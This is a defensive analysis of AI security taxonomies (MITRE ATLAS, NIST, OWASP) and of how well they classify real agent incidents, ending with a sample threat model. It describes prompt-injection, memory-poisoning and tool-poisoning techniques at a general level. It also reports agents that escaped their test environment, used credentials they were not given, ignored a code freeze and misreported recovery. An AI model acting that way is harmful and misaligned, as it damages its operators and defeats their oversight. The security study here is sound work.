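Companies often start from a published catalogue to learn what could go wrong with their agents. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a database of the methods attackers use against AI systems. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security foundation, publishes two lists of ten risks, one for applications built on language models and one for agents.

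### How MITRE organises ATLAS

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. According to Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess*, the project aimed to present attacks on machine learning in the style of ATT&CK, so that security analysts could navigate them. ATT&CK is MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave inside computer networks, and many security teams already used it to plan defences and describe incidents.

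Both catalogues are large tables. Each column is a tactic, which is a goal the attacker has at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. Each cell is a technique for achieving that goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques. A technique can appear in several columns. ATLAS lists "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in three, because an attacker who gets an agent to call a tool may be able to run code, gain permissions or reach another system.

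MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June of that year with 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. The other two are still in the table. AI Model Access covers everything from using a product that contains a model to knowing the model's internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model or crafting adversarial examples. Both describe the classical attacker better than they describe someone who emails an instruction to an AI office assistant.

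### What counts as evidence

A MITRE fact sheet (2023) describes ATLAS as based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. The current rules also allow weaker evidence. Since September 2025, each technique has had one of three grades, defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The examples below are the three sub-techniques of "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" in the July 2026 release of the ATLAS database (MITRE, 2026).

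| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | A malicious tool returns instructions in its output |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | A tool's description contains malicious instructions |
| Realized | A threat actor used it in a real incident | An email tool secretly copies each message to the attacker |

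The grade for tool poisoning as a whole is Realized, so a reader who looks only at the main entry could conclude that attackers have used all three forms. "Realized" means that an attacker used the technique, whether or not anyone recorded a loss.

ATLAS also contains case studies, each labelled as an incident or an exercise, with a named actor, target and date. Twelve of the first 17 are exercises, although Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* calls the case studies "real-world". These 17 cover events from 2016 to early 2023, before agents were common. In one of the five incidents, two people got past the face recognition of a tax office in Shanghai and collected $77 million through fake invoices.

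Even the case studies labeled "incident" are not all hostile attacks. In one, a security researcher found that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. In one of the exercises, two Brown University researchers rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 from published information. The number of case studies is therefore a poor measure of how often criminals attack AI systems.

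### How ATLAS grew

Vectra AI takes its counts for November 2025 from MITRE's changelog. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* reports 57 case studies for the May 2026 release, and the other numbers in the last row come from MITRE's July data.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | None | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 32 | 42 |
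| May–July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 37 | 57 |

The September 2025 release of ATLAS was the first with a substantial set of entries about agents. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE adapt 14 techniques and sub-techniques from its own open-source list. Four are ways to discover an agent's tools, data and triggers, and three are ways to collect data through the agent. Two are ways to steal credentials, and three are ways to poison the agent's context. The other two are changing the agent's configuration and using its tools to send data out. In the same release, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

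A vendor may benefit from a long list of threats, but readers can use MITRE's grades as a partial check. In the July 2026 data, only one of the 14 entries, sending data out through a tool, is graded Realized. The other 13 are graded Demonstrated, which means that researchers have shown they work on realistic systems but ATLAS has no record of their use in the wild.

MITRE added the sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, in October 2025. It covers moving from one compromised system to others. MITRE points out that agents are attractive targets for this because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

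Companies contributed much of the later growth. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to a project whose members include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. MITRE also switched to monthly releases and began publishing rapid reports on new events. In February 2026 it analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team mapped the steps of each attack to look for "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on. A defence against one could stop several attacks.

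The 2026 additions cover many of the entry points described earlier. In an "AI Supply Chain Rug Pull", graded Realized, an attacker publishes a harmless component, waits until people use it and then releases a malicious update. In "AI Agent", a Command and Control technique, an attacker uses an agent already on the victim's system to fetch and run further commands.

The totals also depend on how finely MITRE divides its entries. Tool poisoning has been a single technique since March 2026, and MITRE added three sub-techniques to it in July. At the same time, MITRE created one technique for publishing poisoned AI artefacts, with separate sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. A larger count may therefore reflect more detailed descriptions of known attacks rather than new attacks.

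### One technique from definition to mitigation

"AI Agent Context Poisoning" is a technique in which an adversary manipulates the text an agent's model reads in order to change the agent's behaviour persistently. MITRE places it under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system. MITRE's description of that tactic still gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as the typical means, although an attacker can achieve much the same with an agent by getting one sentence into its memory.

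Persistence distinguishes this technique from "LLM Prompt Injection", which is under Execution. A web page that makes an agent send one email uses only prompt injection. If the page also makes the agent remember to copy the attacker on all future emails, it uses both.

The technique has two sub-techniques. In Memory, the planted text survives into new sessions, as it did in SpAIware. In Thread, it lasts for the rest of one conversation, which may run for weeks and include many people. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one person's message can affect what the agent later does for everyone else. MITRE grades all three entries as Demonstrated.

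The most relevant mitigation is called Memory Hardening. It recommends that developers:

- check who may read or change each memory, separately for each user, agent and session;
- limit the size of the memory and how often it can change;
- record the source of every update and keep earlier versions to restore;
- watch for unusual activity, including repeated updates that the agent wrote itself.

The last recommendation could help catch the second poisoned entries that agents wrote themselves in MemoryDojo. But if the log lists only the agent as the source of such an entry, nobody can trace it to the web page behind the first entry. The record would have to carry the original source forward, which brings back the problem of label creep.

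Memory Hardening is less effective against a poisoned conversation. For that, ATLAS added a mitigation called AI Red Team in July 2026. Testers plant controlled instructions in memories and long-running threads, then check whether the instructions are visible to users, whether they expire and whether anyone can remove them. This is useful for finding the weakness, but developers must work out how to fix it themselves.

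Six of the 37 mitigations in MITRE's database now have "Predictive AI" in their names, including training on adversarial examples, combining several models and cleaning up altered inputs. These are the classical defences, and MITRE now recommends them specifically for models such as classifiers. In October and November 2025, it added eight mitigations for agents. They cover permissions, human approval, memory, the isolation of tools, and checks on tools' inputs and outputs, which should happen outside the agent.

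One of the eight recommends blocking automatic tool calls, or asking the user to confirm them, once untrusted data enters the context. An assistant that reads email all day would then have to ask about nearly every tool call. MITRE allows for this by letting the restriction depend on the possible consequences, and gives similar advice about human approval.

Several of the mitigations in ATLAS would also help when there is no attacker. A spending limit protects a company from an agent stuck in a loop, and an approval step for large payments might have stopped the trading bot that gave away its holdings. But ATLAS presents them as responses to adversaries' techniques, so a reader researching an accident has no obvious way to find them.

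### The NIST taxonomy

NIST AI 100-2 gives attacks on machine learning standard names and arranges them in a hierarchy. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, first separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as language models. It then classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

| Type of AI | Class of attack | What the attacker does |
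|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Evasion | Alters the input to a trained model |
| Predictive | Poisoning | Interferes with the training data or the model |
| Predictive | Privacy | Learns about the training data or copies the model |
| Generative | Supply chain | Supplies poisoned data or a model with a backdoor |
| Generative | Direct prompting | Enters hostile prompts as a user |
| Generative | Indirect prompt injection | Changes content that the model will read |

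The first three rows are the classical families of attack, with model extraction included under privacy. The attacker's objectives also include the familiar ones of violating availability, integrity and privacy. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting a model to produce output its provider has tried to prevent, as in a jailbreak.

The NIST taxonomy further divides indirect prompt injection by the attacker's objective. A hostile web page could keep an assistant busy with endless work, make it give a false summary or make it reveal the user's conversation. By including this class, the taxonomy drops the classical assumption of a fixed input channel but keeps the assumption of an outside attacker.

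The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) has only a short section on agents and no separate attack classes for them. It treats agents as open to the same attacks as the generative models inside them, but with higher stakes because agents have tools. It describes research on agent security as still at an early stage.

That is defensible if an attack on an agent is an ordinary injection with worse consequences. It works less well for harm that builds up over several permitted steps or spreads between agents. The taxonomy has no class for either, because it sorts attacks by what someone does to a model or its inputs.

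Each entry in the NIST taxonomy needs support in published research, which the taxonomy cites throughout. It has no equivalent of MITRE's grades, so an attack's place in the hierarchy does not show whether criminals use it or it has only worked in a laboratory. This is reasonable for a work meant to settle terminology, but it makes the taxonomy a poor guide to what a company should fix first.

NIST has since started other work on agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on how to secure them. The request covered injections, poisoned models, and uncompromised models that still threaten security, for example by pursuing a goal in a way their designers did not intend. This is broader than the 2025 taxonomy, which covers only threats that involve an attacker. In February, the centre launched an initiative on standards for agents, and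 another part of NIST proposed a project on how agents should prove their identity and receive permissions. NIST had also begun drafting security controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents.

### OWASP's list for language-model applications

OWASP published its first Top 10 for language-model applications in 2023. Volunteers wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds until ten were left. The 2025 edition, to which MITRE's July 2026 data refers, contains:

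1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Supply chain
4. Data and model poisoning
5. Improper output handling
6. Excessive agency
7. System prompt leakage
8. Vector and embedding weaknesses
9. Misinformation
10. Unbounded consumption

Improper output handling means passing a model's output to another program without checking it, for example by running it as a database command. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the search systems that find documents for a model to read. Unbounded consumption covers requests that use up so much computing that a service fails or becomes too expensive.

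The OWASP list mixes attacks such as prompt injection, design mistakes such as excessive agency, and bad outcomes such as misinformation, which can come from a model's own errors. This makes the classification untidy, but it lets OWASP include problems that have no attacker.

Excessive agency is the OWASP entry most directly about agents. OWASP gives three causes: tools that can do more than the task requires, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without approval. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to summarise email and installs a mail tool that can also delete messages. The entry applies whether the assistant deletes messages because of a hostile email or because it misunderstood its user. In both cases, the developer could have prevented the loss by choosing a tool that only reads mail.

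### OWASP's list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with contributions from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. It expands on problems that the earlier list mostly grouped under "excessive agency". The examples in the table are invented. The last column shows whether the risk, as OWASP describes it, can arise without an attack.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example | Possible with no attacker? |
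|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Someone changes what the agent is trying to do | An invoice tells the agent to forward the user's mail | No |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | After a vague request to tidy up, the agent deletes files people need | Yes |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone gains access through the agent's identity or permissions | An employee uses the agent's login to read salaries | Usually not |
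| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or other part is malicious or compromised | An update to a calendar tool steals passwords | Usually not |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant to allow | While fixing a bug, the agent runs a command that wipes a disk | Sometimes |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text distorts the agent's later decisions | A web page adds a false bank account to its memory | No |
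| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone reads, changes or fakes messages between agents | A fake message tells the payment agent that a manager has approved an invoice | No |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through several agents or systems | A wrong stock figure makes three agents order too much | Yes |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on the agent too much and accepts something harmful | A confident explanation persuades a manager to approve a fraudulent payment | Sometimes |
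| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its intended role and acts harmfully | An agent told to cut costs deletes the backups | Yes |

Among the OWASP entries, tool misuse, cascading failures and rogue agents most clearly include failures that need no attacker. An ambiguous request can cause an agent to misuse a tool, and a cascade can start with a fact the model made up as easily as with one an attacker planted. OWASP's definition of a rogue agent starts with malicious and compromised agents, but the entry also covers agents that pursue a badly specified goal.

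These entries overlap with the others because they describe different parts of an incident. Goal hijack describes how it starts, cascading failures how it spreads, and rogue agents how the agent then behaves. If a hostile email makes a purchasing agent act against its owner and other agents carry out its instructions, all three apply. The overlap does little harm to a developer checking a design, since each entry suggests a different protection, but anyone counting incidents has to decide whether to record one entry or three.

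The contributors used their judgement to choose and order the ten entries. OWASP cites known exploits and incidents for them, but it does not require a minimum number of real cases or estimate how often each risk occurs. Relying on judgement is useful in a new field because OWASP can include a risk before it harms anyone. However, the list can also reflect what the contributors work on, and people who secure software for a living have probably seen more attacks than accidents.

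### Differences between the catalogues

| | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of classification | A step an adversary takes | A class of attack | A risk to an application |
| Adversary needed? | Yes | Yes | For some entries |
| Evidence for an entry | Research, a demonstration or an incident, with a grade | Published research, without a grade | Contributors' judgement, supported by examples |
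| Intended users | Security analysts, red teams and AI developers | People who design, assess and govern AI systems | Developers and people who secure applications |

The difference in units affects how each source classifies the stranger's email that makes an office assistant send out a confidential contract. ATLAS divides the attack into at least two techniques, an indirect prompt injection and the use of a tool to send data out, so an analyst can look for a place to detect or block each step. In the NIST taxonomy, it is one indirect prompt injection with a privacy objective, which is a convenient label for comparing studies. In OWASP's agentic list, it would be a goal hijack, a category that would point a developer towards limits on what the assistant may do after reading outside mail.

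ATLAS defines its techniques as acts of an adversary, and their descriptions typically begin with what "adversaries may" do. If a hostile web page or a careless colleague puts the same wrong account number into an agent's memory, the agent will make the same wrong payment, but only the first case is context poisoning under ATLAS. This limit makes sense for a security analyst, who has to find and remove an intruder, but a developer who wants to prevent the payment has to deal with both cases.

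The organisations also use one another's work. The July 2026 release of ATLAS cites OWASP pages on tool poisoning and unbounded consumption, and refers readers to an OWASP tool for protecting memory and to a NIST document on the risks of generative AI. Shared terms help people who use more than one catalogue. But the appearance of the same risk in all three is weaker evidence of its importance than three independent assessments would be.

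## How well do these taxonomies classify documented agent failures?

A useful taxonomy has an entry that describes what happened and helps identify the cause. As a small test, the table classifies six incidents described earlier, which range from planned attacks to accidents. It places each one in the classical families of attack (evasion, poisoning, model extraction and privacy attacks), in ATLAS and in OWASP's agentic list. An asterisk marks a placement that MITRE or OWASP has published. The others are interpretations based on the taxonomies' definitions, and readers could reasonably dispute some of them.

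| Incident | Classical family | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP agentic list | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Evasion, for one step | Case study with 12 steps* | Goal hijack (ASI01)* | Several cells |
| SpAIware | None | Memory, a form of context poisoning | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | The cell names the method, not the harm |
| Cursor component changed after approval | None | Supply chain rug pull, or a changed agent configuration | Supply chain (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Wrong cause |
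| Replit deletion | None | None | Rogue agents (ASI10)* | No cell in ATLAS, doubtful cause in OWASP |
| Mistaken wallet transfer | None | None | Tool misuse (ASI02) | No cell in ATLAS, a vague one in OWASP |
| Hugging Face incident | None | Several tactics, if the agents count as the adversary | Rogue agents (ASI10) and at least three others | Several cells, unclear adversary |

The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* database (2026) includes the EchoLeak case study. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that announced the list, uses EchoLeak and the Replit deletion as examples of entries on the list.

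The classical attack families cover only one step of one incident, getting past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak. The other bypasses that Reddy and Gujral list for EchoLeak are not classical attacks. SpAIware resembles poisoning, but the attacker changed a stored note, not the model's training, so retraining on clean data would not have removed the note.

### Attacks that fit several entries

MITRE's record of EchoLeak starts with the researchers writing the hidden instructions and wording the email so that Copilot's search would find it. It ends with the harm a real attack could have done to a company. Each step has its own technique and a link to the next step. Twelve entries for one attack are reasonable because ATLAS classifies steps.

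Baek and colleagues argue that classifying a threat along a single dimension can hide its path from entry point to consequence. Their scheme labels each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the type of agent on which researchers have tested it. EchoLeak's labels would be retrieval, the boundary between outside email and company data, confidentiality and single agent. These labels leave out the order of events, which ATLAS records. OWASP's label, goal hijack, identifies the most important step but not how the data left.

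SpAIware fits ATLAS and OWASP best. MITRE's definition of the relevant technique, *Memory*, mentions planted "instructions that leak private conversations". ATLAS also has case studies of two similar attacks. In one, the researcher behind SpAIware used a shared Google document to give ChatGPT false memories. In the other, the security company Radware planted memories that made ChatGPT collect private information in later sessions.

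But the technique describes how the attacker persists, regardless of the attacker's goal. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes a planted memory that makes ChatGPT stop working for a user in every session until the user deletes it. ATLAS would classify this attack and SpAIware as the same technique. NIST's taxonomy would separate them, because this attack violates availability and SpAIware violates privacy. That distinction is more useful to a company assessing what it could lose than to a security analyst.

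### An entry that suggests the wrong fix

The Cursor flaw looks like a rug pull, ATLAS's term for a supplier turning a trusted component malicious. In MITRE's main example, someone impersonated the email company Postmark by publishing a working tool under its name. After organisations adopted the tool, version 1.0.16 began sending the attacker a hidden copy of every email.

The Cursor attack required only a colleague with access to a shared project, not a dishonest supplier. The flaw was in the editor's own approval check, whereas the label "supply chain" suggests checking suppliers more carefully. The ATLAS technique for changing an agent's configuration fits better, but it covers the attacker's action and not the editor's flaw. Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry, which records how each incident began, has a more exact category. One of its eight options is "conventional vulnerability",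 meaning an ordinary software flaw.

### Accidents

Neither the Replit deletion nor the wallet transfer fits a technique in ATLAS. The closest technique to the Replit case is destroying data through an agent's tools, but both examples MITRE links to it involve hostile instructions. In one, researchers hid a command in a PDF, and Anthropic's computer-use agent deleted a file system. In the other, someone slipped a prompt into a release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, telling it to return computers to "a near-factory state". The Replit deletion involved no planted instruction, so a security team that filed it under this technique would waste time looking for one.

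OWASP's "rogue agents" category can cover the Replit incident, but the label is debatable. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents as showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The Replit agent broke a code freeze and made a false statement about recovery, but it had no access to the documentation on backups, so the statement is weak evidence of concealment. The offline replications also point to the shared database as the cause.

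"Tool misuse" fits the Replit failure at least as well as "rogue agent" does, and it leads more directly to Replit's own remedy, which was to separate the databases. Someone who starts from "rogue agent" is more likely to look for a fault in the model and may leave the databases connected.

The wallet transfer also fits tool misuse, but that label doesn't distinguish between the two proposed explanations, a misplaced decimal point and a bot that had lost track of its balance, which call for different fixes. If the bot had lost track of its balance, the memory entry might also apply. OWASP's entry is about planted text, but the registry's rule only requires stored context to be "corrupted", so two careful people could classify the same accident differently.

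There was little to compare OWASP's public list of incidents with. In May, ppcvote (2026), a contributor, pointed out that the list had no entries on agents that carry out cryptocurrency transactions, and proposed adding three incidents. One involved Freysa, a game agent whose only rule was never to approve an outgoing transfer. ppcvote classified that incident as goal hijack and exploitation of human trust. Those categories would not describe an agent that made the same mistake by itself.

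### The Hugging Face incident

ATLAS is more useful to Hugging Face's security staff than to OpenAI's staff for classifying the Hugging Face incident. The agents stole credentials and collected data, and ATLAS has tactics for both. Hugging Face's staff could probably have used ATT&CK just as well, since the agents broke into ordinary production systems. OpenAI's staff needed to understand why their own agents had done this, but ATLAS has no entry for an impossible task or for staff who let a test continue after an alert. None of the five case studies that MITRE added on 31 July 2026 covers the incident.

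Under the registry's rules, at least four OWASP entries apply. The agents acted outside their task (rogue agents), left their test environment (unexpected code execution), used credentials they were not supposed to have (identity and privilege abuse) and spread their methods to one another (cascading failures). The entry for insecure communication between agents probably does not apply, although the message board was central to the incident. That entry requires someone to forge, intercept or alter a message, and most of the messages were what the agents meant to send.

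The wallet transfer and the Hugging Face incident are the fairest tests of OWASP's list because they happened after its publication. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, OWASP designed the entries "explicitly to respond to" risks such as EchoLeak and the Replit deletion, so those two should be expected to fit. For the later incidents, the list has one very broad entry and four overlapping ones. Two incidents are too few to judge the list by, but a much larger set shows similar results.

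### Ten categories for 451 incidents

Kumar and colleagues compared all 487 records in their registry with OWASP's agentic list. They marked 36 as outside its scope, mostly errors of perception or planning by systems without generative AI. They assigned each of the other 451 at least one of the list's ten codes.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in the registry | 487 |
| Records within the scope of OWASP's list | 451 |
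| Records in scope without a code | 0 |
| Codes assigned | 964 |
| Average codes per record in scope | 2.14 |
| Records with more than one code | 350 (78%) |

This full coverage is partly a result of the method. Of the 451 records, 271 keep at least one code that the curator chose earlier, and five have codes from a deliberate exception to the rules. The remaining 175, or 39%, have only codes assigned by written rules. The rules mostly use information already in the record, such as how the incident began, and use titles or notes where that is not enough. Kumar and colleagues warn that complete coverage does not validate the mapping. They use the codes to search the registry and advise against using them to estimate how common each risk is.

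A list with high coverage may also fail to distinguish one problem from another. Suppose a company has ten incidents, five caused by hostile text and five by vague requests. A list with the single entry "an agent used a tool harmfully" covers all ten but puts them in the same category. A list with the single entry "an agent followed hostile text" covers only five, but the company can use it to pick out the incidents that a better defence against injection might have prevented.

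OWASP's list is far better than the one-entry list, but some of its categories also group failures that need different remedies. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Amazon Q attack as an example of tool misuse, which is also the best category for the wallet transfer. The Amazon Q attacker used a token with excessive permissions to change the product's code, so the obvious remedy is to protect the release process, but that would not have prevented the wallet transfer.

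The rogue-agent category is even broader in the registry, where it includes agents operated by an adversary. A criminal's agent that follows its instructions exactly can therefore receive the same classification code as an agent that ignores its owner.

Assigning several codes to a record can help separate attacks from accidents. Tool misuse together with goal hijack suggests an attack, while tool misuse alone may be an accident. Ten codes allow 1,023 combinations, more than enough to distinguish 451 records. But this works only if people apply the codes consistently, which nobody has tested for this mapping.

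The registry has a separate field that distinguishes accidents from attacks, which let Kumar and colleagues count 92 failures without an attacker. They could not have done this with the OWASP codes alone. Another field records how each incident began, and 113 of the 487 records are marked "other" in it. The field's named categories therefore don't cover every incident, but researchers can use the "other" records to see where the scheme needs work.

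Security teams have had a similar problem with ATT&CK. A case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon from MITRE's research centre, listed by Sundar, found that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in how fully defences deal with each one.

### Scoring the frameworks against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in nine categories, and scores 16 frameworks on how well each covers them. OWASP's agentic initiative came first with 65.3%, and ATLAS scored 52.8%. OWASP did best on system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office did best on development and operation.

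The abstract also says that no framework covers most of any single category. This seems to contradict OWASP's score, because a framework that covers 65.3% of the whole list must cover at least that much of at least one category.

The scale may explain the contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, a framework that covers none of the threats still scores 33.3%. The last column below shows where each average falls between the lowest and highest possible scores.

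| | Published score | Average on a scale of 1 to 3 | Distance from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic initiative | 65.3% | 1.96 | 48% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 1.58 | 29% |
| A framework that covers nothing | 33.3% | 1.00 | 0% |

On this reading, OWASP falls just short of half, which is consistent with the abstract. The published percentages would then overstate how well every framework does and understate the gap between OWASP and ATLAS. This explanation is only an inference, but 65.3% probably does not mean "about two thirds of the threats".

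The list of threats also has problems. A generative AI model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats from an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems. The abstract says that "domain experts" validated the threats, but the paper describes an initial review by one professional with a certificate from Nvidia. When the paper appeared, a literature search was still under way to establish which threats are already in use, which have only worked in demonstrations and which are still speculative.

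Nguyen and colleagues also told the model to explain how each threat differs from those that NIST and others had already documented. This is a sensible way to find new threats, but it makes the resulting list an unfair test of older frameworks. Threats absent from NIST's publications were more likely to make the list, so those publications were likely to score badly.

Some of the threats overlap heavily. One entry warns that coding assistants may run tools while suggesting code without telling the user, and that chat windows may not show which tool produced an answer. Two later entries each repeat one of these points. A framework that missed the problem could lose marks for it more than once, depending on how the scoring groups the entries.

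Other threats need no attacker. In one example, a user asks for customer data and then for quarterly revenue, and the agent combines the two databases without the user realising. This is a reasonable concern, but ATLAS could not include it without changing its purpose, so its score partly measures scope rather than quality. The study provides some evidence that OWASP's agentic work covers more agent risks than ATLAS does, as the six incidents also suggest, but the study's percentages are too uncertain to guide a company's choice between them.

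### Is it a fault that ATLAS omits accidents?

ATLAS leaves out accidents because its scope is limited to what adversaries do, and there are good reasons for that limit. MITRE's links between the steps of an attack help an analyst who finds one technique in use work out what the intruder needed beforehand and is likely to try next. When an agent deletes a database by mistake, there is no planned next step to predict, and adding such cases would make the catalogue less useful for finding intruders.

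The defence is weaker in the first days after an incident, when nobody knows whether there was an attacker. A deleted database looks the same whether the cause was an attack or an accident. Investigators who have only ATLAS can describe a possible attack in detail, but they can't describe a possible accident equally well. They may therefore conclude too early that there was an attack, or close the case when they find no intruder. They can address this by also using a source on accidents, which doesn't have to come from MITRE.

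ATLAS is not a complete list of what can go wrong, and there is little evidence that organisations treat it as one. The closest example is the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), which assesses ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists against "the full range of AI risks". The report gives ATLAS a "No" for content safety, which ATLAS was never meant to cover. It also gives ATLAS a "No" for tools and systems with several agents, although MITRE had added a substantial set of entries about agents three months earlier. Cisco's own framework gets a "Yes" in all seven areas.

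Chang and colleagues use these grades to argue for a broader framework than ATLAS alone, but their alternative may not solve the problem either. One part lists 19 goals an attacker might have and the methods for reaching them, and the other lists 25 categories of harmful content. An agent that deletes a live database by accident fits neither part well.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, use ATLAS more carefully, testing it on the security threats it is meant to cover. They collected 93 threats (26 from ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers) and looked for security threats that ATLAS lacked.

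A public index called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* maps every one of its more than 7,000 entries to ATLAS, both OWASP lists and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. This is reasonable if the index contains only attacks and security flaws. If it also contains accidents, each one would have to be matched with an adversary's technique, and someone counting the results would then count it as an attack.

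OWASP's documents are widely used too. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to its agentic threat guidance or build it into products. This makes errors in the guidance more harmful, but it does not show that either company relies on OWASP's list alone.

Incident reporting has the same division between attacks and accidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, found proposals for reporting security incidents in AI systems without agents and agent incidents unrelated to security. It found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. Someone reporting an agent failure may therefore have to decide what kind of incident it was before choosing a form. For example, a form for accidents would have seemed wrong when Hugging Face published its disclosure.

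## How should a threat model for an agent be written?

Before an incident, a company can plan for attacks and accidents together. It can start with what it must not lose, then work out how an attacker could take it and how the agent could destroy it during ordinary work.

### A coding agent with deployment credentials

Suppose a company runs a booking site for small hotels and keeps the code in a public repository. Its coding agent reads the issues people file there, writes a fix, runs the project's tests and deploys the new version. The threat model begins with what must not happen:

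1. Bookings disappear or change.
2. Passwords, keys or customers' data leave the company.
3. Code that no engineer has reviewed runs on the live site.
4. The live site stays broken after a deployment.

None of these outcomes includes a cause, because a lost booking costs the hotel the same whether an attacker or a misconfigured test deleted it.

The threat model should next list the agent's permissions, which are often broader than anyone intended. This agent can change any branch of the code, run any command on the build machine and install packages from the internet. It can read a settings file with the address and password of the database that the tests use. Its deployment key works for both the live site and staging, a private copy where engineers try out changes. As OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential does not establish which actions are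 authorised, so the team should write down, next to each permission, the task that needs it. Fixing an issue requires creating a new branch but not changing the others, so the team can remove the agent's permission to change them.

The team then lists who can write into the agent's context. Anyone with an account can file an issue or propose a code change, known as a pull request. Package authors and colleagues who edit the project's instructions for the agent also write text it will read. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) describes an instruction hidden in a file of coding rules, using characters that the screen does not show. An engineer who opened the file would have seen only a request to write secure code. The paper also describes an attack that needs very little persuasion. The attacker publishes a fake Python package and opens a pull request that adds it to the project.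 When a developer asks the agent to help test open pull requests, the agent installs the package, and the installation runs the attacker's code. The list should therefore also include everyone whose code the agent runs.

Ordinary hazards are harder to find because nobody put them there to do harm. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, coding agents account for 21 of the 25 incidents in which an agent acted on the wrong target. The team has to look for normal steps with unexpected effects. Here, as in the Replit replication, the tests delete and rebuild a table in the live database because someone has entered that database's address in the settings file. The commands for deploying to staging and to the live site differ by one word. A cleanup script follows links out of the project folder, so it can delete files elsewhere. In a replication of a similar mistake, GPT-5.6-luna deleted files through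 links in all 30 repeated sessions.

Finally, the team chooses a check outside the model for each outcome.

| Bad outcome | By attack | By accident | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings disappear | An issue persuades the agent to run a delete command | The tests rebuild a table in the live database | The build machine has no password for the live database and no connection to it |
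| Secrets leave the company | A malicious package reads a key and sends it out | The agent posts a log containing a password in a public issue | A separate service holds the keys, the build machine can contact only a package server, and a filter scans public posts |
| Unreviewed code goes live | A hidden instruction adds a backdoor to the fix | The agent confuses staging with the live site | The deployment service accepts only the exact version an engineer approved |
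| The site stays broken | A pull request makes the new version crash | The agent reaches its step limit halfway through a deployment | The deployment service tests the site and restores the old version if it fails |

The package server also needs protection, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached the internet through a similar service. Approval also has to cover the exact version. When Wang and colleagues replicated a tool that changes after approval, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions if approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 if it depended on a hash, a short code that changes whenever the tool's description does. The engineer's review is probably the weakest of these checks, because a person can miss a well-hidden backdoor in a long change.

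### What a classical threat model would have missed

In a classical threat model of the same agent, the asset to protect would be the model, the attacker would be an outsider who edits the text of an issue, and the harm would be a wrong output, such as a faulty fix. Testers would alter a few hundred issues and count the faulty fixes. They would catch some of the hidden instructions to add a backdoor. Classical tests for poisoned training data would also be worth running.

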